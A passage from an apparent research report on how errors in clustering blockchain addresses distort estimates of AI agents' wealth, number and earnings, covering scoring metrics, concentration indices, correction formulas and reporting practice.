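*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* describes a way to take finished clusters apart. The method works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each address into a list of numbers, using features such as the amounts it sent and received and when it was active. It also mixes in the features of the addresses it traded with, and of their trading partners.
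2. Training adjusts the network so that addresses from the same heuristic cluster get similar lists and addresses from different clusters get dissimilar ones.
3. Within each heuristic cluster, a program joins the most similar addresses first, then the most similar groups, until one group remains. It records how dissimilar the two sides were at each merge.
4. The program undoes every merge above a chosen level of dissimilarity.

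The network learns from clusters that already contain errors. This can still work if most clusters are correct, because the addresses joined by a false merge then look unlike those usually found together in one cluster.

The researchers tested the method on 500 transactions involving addresses with known owners, mostly companies, and checked whether it treated pairs of those addresses correctly:

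| Share of labelled pairs | Heuristics alone | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly joined | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| Wrongly joined | 22.7% | 8.8% |
| Wrongly kept apart | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| Correctly kept apart | 18.9% | 32.8% |

False merges fell by more than half, and pairwise precision rose from 65% to 79%, but recall fell from 73% to 56%. The method can only split clusters, so it can't add a true link that the heuristics missed.

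These figures come from the best of several settings the researchers tried on the same test. With a different measure of dissimilarity between groups, the balanced accuracy was 60.5%, hardly better than the 59.2% of the heuristics alone. Building the hierarchy is also hard to scale, which is one reason the tests used small excerpts of the blockchain.

Both methods did poorly on CoinJoins, which are joint transactions in which every input should belong to a different person. In a test on 500 of them, the heuristics, without a CoinJoin filter, separated none of the pairs of inputs, and the splitting method separated only 14%. The network had learned that addresses close together in the transaction graph usually share an owner, and people who join the same CoinJoin are very close together. After extra training on other CoinJoins, the network separated 51.5% of the pairs.

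The network might make the same error with agents of unrelated customers on one platform, since they pay the same services and receive money from the same treasury. Further training would require examples of such agents with known, separate controllers.

### Several addresses with one key

Key matching links addresses without any guess about behaviour. It connects Bitcoin addresses to Ethereum accounts, and it also works within Bitcoin, where a single key can have several addresses in different formats.

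In *Quality over Quantity*, Smolenkova, Larionov and colleagues (2026) used a method of this kind called KeyLinker, which they describe as producing no false merges. When they added its links to models for detecting illicit payments among multi-party transactions, the F1 score of the three best types of model rose by about one to three percentage points. Adding a change heuristic to KeyLinker mostly lowered the score slightly. These results fit the view that a few certain links can be more useful than many doubtful ones, although the test measured crime detection, not cluster accuracy.

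"No false merges" has a few exceptions besides leaked keys. With threshold signatures, several parties each hold part of a key and sign together, though Stütz and colleagues consider this uncommon so far. An address that requires signatures from two of three people is also harder to attribute, because recognising one person's key shows at most that they share control.

Even a link that is certain can spread existing errors. Stütz and colleagues started with clusters from the common-input heuristic and merged those that contained addresses with the same key, which reduced 618.8 million clusters to 616.8 million. If a CoinJoin has already put a stranger's address in one of those clusters, a correct key match brings that address into the larger cluster. It is safer to treat key matches as fixed and, when two clusters they join seem to conflict, to look for the false link among the heuristic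 ones.

Key matching does little for agents that stay on Base, where an ordinary account's key has only one address.

### Scoring the same mistakes in four ways

Whether a repair is worth the false splits it causes depends on how the analyst scores the result. Suppose that, of 11 addresses, agent A has six, agents B and C have two each, and a company treasury that no agent controls has one. Each agent address holds $10, and the treasury address holds $900. The analyst knows one address for each agent and counts all the money in that address's cluster as agent-held.

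A cautious clustering splits A into two groups of three and gets everything else right. An eager clustering keeps A together but puts the treasury in B's cluster. Here are the precision, recall and F1 for each:

| What the score counts | Cautious | Eager |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of addresses | 1.00, 0.47, F1 0.64 | 0.89, 1.00, F1 0.94 |
| Single addresses | 1.00, 0.73, F1 0.84 | 0.88, 1.00, F1 0.94 |
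| Whole clusters | 0.60, 0.75, F1 0.67 | 0.67, 0.50, F1 0.57 |
| Money | 1.00, 0.70, F1 0.82 | 0.10, 1.00, F1 0.18 |

The pair score strongly favours the eager clustering because A has 15 of the 17 true pairs, and splitting it loses nine of them.

The address score measures, for each address, what share of its cluster has the same controller and what share of its controller's addresses are in the cluster. It then averages these shares over all addresses. Large groups still count for more, but their weight grows in proportion to their size rather than roughly the square of their size, so the gap narrows.

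The whole-cluster score counts only exact matches. The cautious clustering recovers B, C and the treasury exactly, while the eager one recovers only A and C. Because a cluster with one wrong address scores the same as one with a thousand wrong addresses, the score is harsh on large services but reasonable for agents with two or three wallets.

The cautious clustering includes $70 of the agents' $100. The eager one includes $1,000, of which $900 belongs to the company. One wrong address among 11 makes the estimate ten times the true value but barely affects the pair score.

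Published comparisons have the same problem, as the variation across Müller and colleagues' nine metrics showed. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* reports that one version of the network scored higher on normalised mutual information, which measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, while a different version scored higher on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement on pairs beyond chance. Both metrics compared the output with heuristic clusters, so neither could show which version was closer to true ownership.

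Some scores don't measure correctness. Schnoering and colleagues use a clustering ratio, which measures how far a heuristic reduces the number of separate entities. They rightly present it as a measure of reduction only, because putting every address on the blockchain into one cluster would give the greatest possible reduction.

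## What clustering errors do to estimates of agent-held wealth

Both clusterings of the 11 addresses in the last example give the right number of agents, three, even though the eager one overstates their money tenfold. Since an error can distort one estimate without affecting another, it helps to distinguish four quantities: the total that agents hold, the number of holders, how concentrated the money is among them, and how much they earn.

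An analyst would usually get the total by taking every cluster that contains an address labelled as an agent's and adding up the balances. The effect of an error then depends on which wallets have a label:

| Error | Total | Number of holders | Concentration | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents merged | unchanged | too low | too high by most measures | too low if they pay each other |
| One agent split, both parts labelled | unchanged | too high | too low by most measures | too high if the parts pay each other |
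| One agent split, one part unlabelled | too low | unchanged | depends on the agent's size | too high or too low |
| An agent merged with somebody else's wallet | too high | unchanged | usually too high | usually too high |

Estimated earnings in the third row can be too high or too low because the analyst misses customers' payments to the unlabelled part but counts transfers from that part as income.

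Clustering errors among labelled agents only move money from one agent to another, so they don't change the estimated total. The total changes only when a cluster includes money that doesn't belong to an agent, or when the clustering fails to link an agent's wallet to a labelled one.

The number of holders has no such protection, although errors in it can cancel out. An analyst who finds 10,000 holders may have made no mistakes, or 3,000 false merges and 3,000 false splits. On Bitcoin the count is probably too high, since Tovanich and colleagues think the common-input heuristic misses addresses much more often than it merges them wrongly.

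### A thousand wallets of $10,000

Suppose an agent and its copies have 1,000 wallets with $10,000 in each, and can pool the money. If no heuristic links the wallets, an analyst who has labels marking them all as agent-held will report 1,000 separate holders, each too small to buy a $1 million computing cluster. The total of $10 million will be correct, but the analyst will miss that the agent and its copies could together buy ten clusters.

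A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), adds up the squares of all the holders' percentage shares. A single holder with everything scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. If clustering falsely splits that holder into a thousand equal ones, each has 0.1% and the index falls to 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, near the bottom of its scale.

The Gini coefficient runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one of many holders has everything. It is 0 for a thousand equal holders and also for a single holder, because there is no other holder to compare with, so mistaking one case for the other would not change it. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) uses the single-holder case to argue that the Gini measures inequality and is the wrong tool for measuring decentralisation.

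Merging two holders with shares a and b always raises the HHI by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, but the Gini can rise or fall. For example, four wallets holding $10, $10, $10 and $30 have a Gini of 0.25 and an HHI of 3,333. If the three $10 wallets belong to one agent, there are only two holders, with $30 each. Merging the three wallets therefore lowers the Gini to 0 and raises the HHI to 5,000.

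Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization*, saw the HHI respond this way in Bitcoin data. From 2016 onwards, the index for bitcoin holdings was higher when they grouped addresses by known owner than when they didn't, though they note that the Gini need not have risen. In another study, cited by Hussain, Ahmad and Rehmani (2026) in *Crypto-Microeconomics*, clustering addresses raised Bitcoin's Gini from 0.65 to 0.73. Most of the measurement studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed did no clustering, so they probably made ownership and block production look more dispersed than they were.

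The relayers that submit x402 payments show how large the effect can be. Ling and colleagues calculated an HHI of 292 across the 129 relayer addresses on Base. But one company runs many of those addresses and handles 63.54% of the payments. If addresses are grouped by company, its share alone contributes 63.54², or about 4,040, to the HHI. Ovezik and colleagues quote thresholds from American competition authorities, which call a market unconcentrated below 1,500 and highly concentrated above 2,500.

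Empty and nearly empty wallets can also raise the Gini coefficient. Holdings of 3, 2 and 1 have a Gini of 0.22, and adding a fourth holder with nothing raises it to 0.42. Researchers therefore often drop small balances, but the choice of cut-off can reverse the result. In Ovezik and colleagues' Bitcoin data, the Gini for the 1,000 richest holders tended to fall over time when the Gini for all holders rose (a rank correlation of −0.93).

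They recommend applying any minimum balance after clustering, which matters a good deal for agents. If an agent has 50 wallets with $60 each, a $100 minimum applied to single wallets removes all $3,000 from the data. The same minimum applied to clusters keeps the agent in the data, as long as the clustering has grouped enough of its wallets together.

### Correcting the total

If an analyst knows the error rates by value, correcting the total is easy. Call the estimate E, the true total T, and the part of the estimate that agents really hold C. Value-weighted precision is the share of the counted money that is agents', and value-weighted recall is the share of agents' money that the analyst counted:

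precision = C / E

recall = C / T

So C equals E × precision, and it also equals T × recall. Setting the two equal and dividing by recall gives

true total = estimate × precision / recall

The formula recovers the $100 in the 11-address example from either clustering. The calculation is $70 × 1.00 / 0.70 for the cautious clustering and $1,000 × 0.10 / 1.00 for the eager one.

No study has measured these rates for agents' money. To see what the formula does with realistic numbers, one can borrow the rates that Müller and colleagues found for the plain common-input rule and the coverage that Lubbertsen and colleagues found for Chainalysis, and apply them to an estimate of $100 million:

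| Assumed precision and recall | Agents' money counted | Others' money counted | Agents' money missed | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 and 0.44 | $36 million | $64 million | $46 million | $82 million |
| 1 and 0.9485 | $100 million | none | $5 million | $105 million |
| 1 and 0.2454 | $100 million | none | $307 million | $407 million |

In the top row, the estimate is only 22% too high because the missed money offsets most of the wrongly counted money. Nearly two thirds of the counted money still belongs to somebody else. The estimate would be good enough for someone who only wants the total, but not for a court that wanted to freeze the agents' wallets, since $64 million of the frozen money would belong to other people.

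The other two rows assume no false merges at all, and the answer still varies by a factor of almost four.

These dollar figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Both studies tested services such as exchanges and drug markets, and their rates measure the share of addresses found, not the share of money. These shares can differ greatly because most addresses of a big service are empty most of the time. Hussain and colleagues found that 96% of 223,558 labelled Bitcoin clusters were empty in July 2025. Suppose a service has 10,000 addresses, keeps 90% of its money at one of them, and spreads the rest evenly. A tool that finds 24.54% of the addresses captures about 92% of the money if it finds the main one, and about 2% if it doesn't.

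The corrected total is also sensitive to small errors in precision and recall. If each could be off by 0.10 in either direction, the $82 million estimate could range from $48 million to $135 million.

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because an analyst can inspect the wallets included in an estimate, while missed wallets look like the millions that have nothing to do with agents. The same problem arises in record linkage, the matching of records about one person across different files. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) calls missed links particularly difficult to detect and considers it more feasible to estimate the share of links that are false.

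### Counting agents from two lists

Record linkage also offers a way to estimate how many agents exist, including ones that appear on no list. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If two lists each contain part of a population, and being on one doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, then

population = (length of list A × length of list B) / number on both

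Suppose a registry lists 2,000 working agents, payment records show 3,000, and 600 appear in both. The registry contains 600 of the 3,000 paying agents, or a fifth, so it presumably contains a fifth of all agents, which would put the total at 10,000.

The analyst has to recognise the same agent on both lists, which is a clustering problem. If the analyst finds only 300 of the 600 true matches, the estimate doubles to 20,000. If the analyst finds all 600 but adds 200 false ones, the estimate drops to 7,500. Missed matches are a serious risk because agents that work through the escrow marketplace described earlier receive their money at addresses that never appear as wallets in the ERC-8004 registry.

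*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) deals with this by inferring the true overlap from the observed links and their estimated accuracy. The true overlap is the number of links times precision, divided by recall, which is the same form as the correction for money. With 400 links, a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, the overlap is 600, and the population estimate falls from 15,000 to 10,000.

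*Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) estimates population size from the parameters of the linkage model, without deciding which pairs of records match. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a cut-off for accepting links or measure how many errors it caused. This is attractive for wallets, where most links are a matter of degree, but the model's probabilities would still have to be right.

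A larger worry is that the two lists are probably not independent, because agents that advertise tend to be on both and agents that hide on neither. The overlap is then larger than chance would make it and the estimate is too low. Better linking would not fix this. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes a related bias in which groups whose records link less often drop out of the analysis. (Statisticians developed these methods largely for surveys and registers of people, so applying any of them to wallets is an extrapolation.)

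### One exchange wallet

When wallet balances are very unequal, even a few clustering errors can greatly distort the estimated total. Suppose 1,000 agents hold $10,000 each, and the analyst's only error is to add an exchange wallet holding $500 million to one agent's cluster. The estimate rises from $10 million to $510 million.

Of the 1,000 clusters, 999 are correct, but they hold only about $10 million of the $510 million total, so precision is 99.9% by count and about 2% by value. An analyst who put the 99.9% into the correction formula would lower the estimate only to $509.5 million. The median holding is still $10,000, which would suggest that something is wrong with the mean of $510,000.

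Even a very low error rate would not rule this out. If each of the 1,000 clusters has a one in 1,000 chance of including such a wallet, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Reducing that chance to below 5% would require an error rate of about one in 20,000 per cluster.

Something close to this happened with CryptoLocker, a ransomware program. Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, took four addresses that an earlier study had attributed to it and estimated its income with different methods, all up to the same day in December 2017:

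| Method | Addresses counted | Estimated income |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the four addresses only | 4 | $11.4 million |
| Payments to everything in their common-input clusters | 12,770,529 | $26.4 billion |
| The same, without expanding two suspect addresses | 970 | $12.0 million |
| The same, counting only payments of the expected size and date | 970 | $313,330 |

One of the suspect addresses was a customer's deposit address at the exchange BTC-e, so the rule added the exchange to the cluster. The other belonged to a huge false cluster that had formed around an address whose private key was an empty string, which anyone could have guessed. Gomez and colleagues doubt that either address had anything to do with CryptoLocker.

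The $26.4 billion estimate counts the same coins each time they move, so it corresponds to 134 million bitcoin, more than six times as many as can ever exist. That made the error easy to spot, but a smaller one might have been missed. When the researchers kept the false clusters and counted only payments that fitted CryptoLocker's known prices and dates, they still got $32.8 million, about a hundred times the final figure, because thousands of the 27 million payments will have the right size by accident.

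Researchers found that only 66 (0.7%) of the 8,816 criminal addresses in their collection that had received money belonged to services such as exchanges. A public list of labelled services missed nine of these. If the researchers had missed them too, their estimate for giveaway scams would have been $6.1 billion instead of $12.2 million.

The same issue came up in American politics in October 2023, when lawmakers were citing estimates of how much cryptocurrency financed terrorism. Fortune (2023) quotes a Chainalysis report warning against counting all the activity of a service provider that terrorists had used as terrorist financing. Only the provider knows which deposits and withdrawals belong to which customer. Estimates of agents' wealth would have this problem at any platform that pools customers' funds.

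Missing addresses can also badly distort a total. DeadBolt, another ransomware program, gave each victim a different address. Gomez and colleagues found 34 paid addresses through services that scan the internet for infected machines, which suggested an income of $63,000. Clustering added nothing, because the criminals had not yet moved the money. But DeadBolt's operators, unusually, posted each victim's decryption key on the blockchain after payment. The researchers searched for those postings and found nearly all the payments, worth $2.47 million, or 39 times the first estimate.

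An agent that only accumulates money probably wouldn't announce its receipts like this, and an analyst who knew a few of its addresses would find it just as hard to identify the rest. Missed addresses can lower an estimate of agents' wealth by at most everything the agents have, while a false merge can add any balance on the blockchain.

### Income from the agent's own wallets

An analyst who mistakes one agent for two still counts its holdings only once, because each dollar is at one address at any given moment. Estimates of earnings lack this advantage because they add up payments over time, and one dollar can be part of many payments.

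*Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone, 2025) gives an example in which a transaction moves 3 ada, Cardano's currency, but 2 of them go to another of the sender's addresses, so only 1 ada changes hands. If an agent moves the same $50 back and forth between two wallets, one transfer a day for a month, an analyst who takes the wallets for separate agents would count $1,500 in combined earnings.

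Transfers between addresses with the same owner make up much of the activity on a blockchain. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) attributes 90% of Bitcoin's volume to clusters paying themselves and to money passing through chains of short-lived addresses. When Gomez and colleagues removed payments that came from the criminals' own known addresses, their estimate of the criminals' total income fell by 76%, from about 172,000 bitcoin to 41,000. This filter works only if the analyst knows that both addresses belong to the same group, so every remaining false split leaves some internal transfers counted as income.

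The best example involving agents is the lnpay loop on Base, a group of 337 wallets that received an average of $3,743 each in x402 payments. Only 93 cents per wallet came from outside the group. At $20 a day, the full amount would rent a server for each wallet for about six months, while the outside money would cover about an hour. An analyst who failed to link the wallets and counted each as a separate agent would conclude that hundreds of agents were supporting themselves.

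Ling and colleagues also compute an inflation factor for each cluster, which is its total number of payments divided by the number that go to outsiders. The factor is about 108 for the cluster around t54 and about 7,800 for ainalyst, where 1,139 of nearly nine million payments went outside. By their calculation, the fees for all 136.7 million x402 payments on Base came to about $355,583, or about a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. A company could therefore have made its agents look busy for almost nothing, so an analyst can't assume that false income is always accidental.

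False merges hide real income. If a heuristic puts two unrelated agents that trade with each other in one cluster, their sales to each other look like internal transfers and are not counted as income. If it merged every address into one cluster, the agents would appear to be very rich but have no income.

Holdings and earnings require opposite treatment of the operator's treasury. Suppose an operator keeps $900 in a treasury and sends the agent $300 a month, and the agent also sells $40 worth of data. If the analyst doesn't know that the treasury belongs to the operator, the agent seems to earn $340. Merging the treasury into the agent's cluster corrects the earnings to $40 but adds $900 to the agent's holdings. It is better to record the treasury as a related party and exclude its balance from the agent's total and its payments from the agent's income.

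Labelling wallets by association can also distort estimates of what the money is for. Foley and colleagues (2019) estimated that more than 46% of bitcoin transactions were illegal, while Makarov and Schoar found that illegal trade, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of volume. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since the higher estimate leaves out trading at exchanges. But Foley and colleagues also counted any cluster as illegal if most of its transactions were with illegal clusters, then applied the rule again to the result. Makarov and Schoar say this widened the gap by bringing in long chains of addresses that only passed money along. An analyst who labelled every wallet that mostly deals with AI agents as another agent would risk the same error.

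### How to report an estimate

An estimate of agents' wealth should be a range, because a single figure such as $82 million would conceal most of these problems. The analyst can calculate the range by putting the best and worst plausible rates into the correction formula. With the borrowed rates, precision could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1 and recall from 0.2454 to 0.9485, which turns $100 million into a range of $38 million to $407 million. Ling and colleagues similarly gave lower and upper figures for independent x402 spending, with the upper about 108 times the lower, and did not pick a value in between.

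The total should also be reported without the largest cluster. In the exchange example, this lowers the estimate from $510 million to just under $10 million, which shows how much it depends on one cluster. In a real dataset, Hussain and colleagues attributed 5,408.54 bitcoin to individuals, mainly people whose forum usernames could be tied to an address. Of the 3,907 such clusters with money in them, one held 4,928.73 bitcoin, or 91% of the total. That cluster may belong to a rich individual, or to a service if a forum user had posted their deposit address at that service. The study's estimate of individuals' wealth therefore depends mostly on whether one label is right.

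Comparing estimates with and without the largest cluster shows the analyst which cluster to check by hand, but not whether that cluster is wrong. Among the investment agents discussed earlier, Giza had 97% of the reported assets, so leaving it out would remove nearly everything the estimate is meant to measure.

Figures should be separate for each strength of link, starting with the strongest evidence. The numbers in this example are invented:

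| Links accepted | Total | Holders | Largest holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labelled addresses only | $4 million | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Matching keys and joint spending | $6 million | 900 | $200,000 |
| Shared first funder as well | $9 million | 600 | $1 million |
| Similar timing as well | $75 million | 150 | $66 million |

Some growth between rows is normal, since each kind of evidence adds wallets that the stricter ones missed. The jump in the last row is suspicious because a single new $66 million cluster appears there. A reader who distrusts timing evidence can use the $9 million estimate instead. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* produces a hierarchy of clusters that an analyst can cut at several levels. This would suit this kind of table, although the levels reflect how similar the addresses are, not what kind of evidence links them.

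Error rates should be measured in money. To estimate precision, the analyst can pick counted dollars at random and check who controls the address holding each one, a technique financial auditors use. This samples balances in proportion to their size. In the exchange example, the exchange would hold about 98 of 100 dollars picked this way, while a check of 100 randomly chosen clusters would miss it nine times out of ten. If agents control 70 of 100 sampled dollars, precision is about 0.70, give or take 0.09.

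Measuring recall requires agents whose wallets are all known, such as test agents that laboratories could run. The analyst would report the share of these agents' money that the clustering found. If one agent holds most of the money, that share depends little on the others, so the analyst would also report it without that agent.

Finally, others need to be able to repeat the estimate. Gomez and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of criminals' bitcoin income and found that only two gave the exact block at which they stopped counting, and eight released their starting addresses. Five of the studies estimated CryptoLocker's income, with results from $310,472 to $1.1 million, and it was hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the data. The researchers could trace the $26.4 billion to two bad addresses because the earlier study had published all four.
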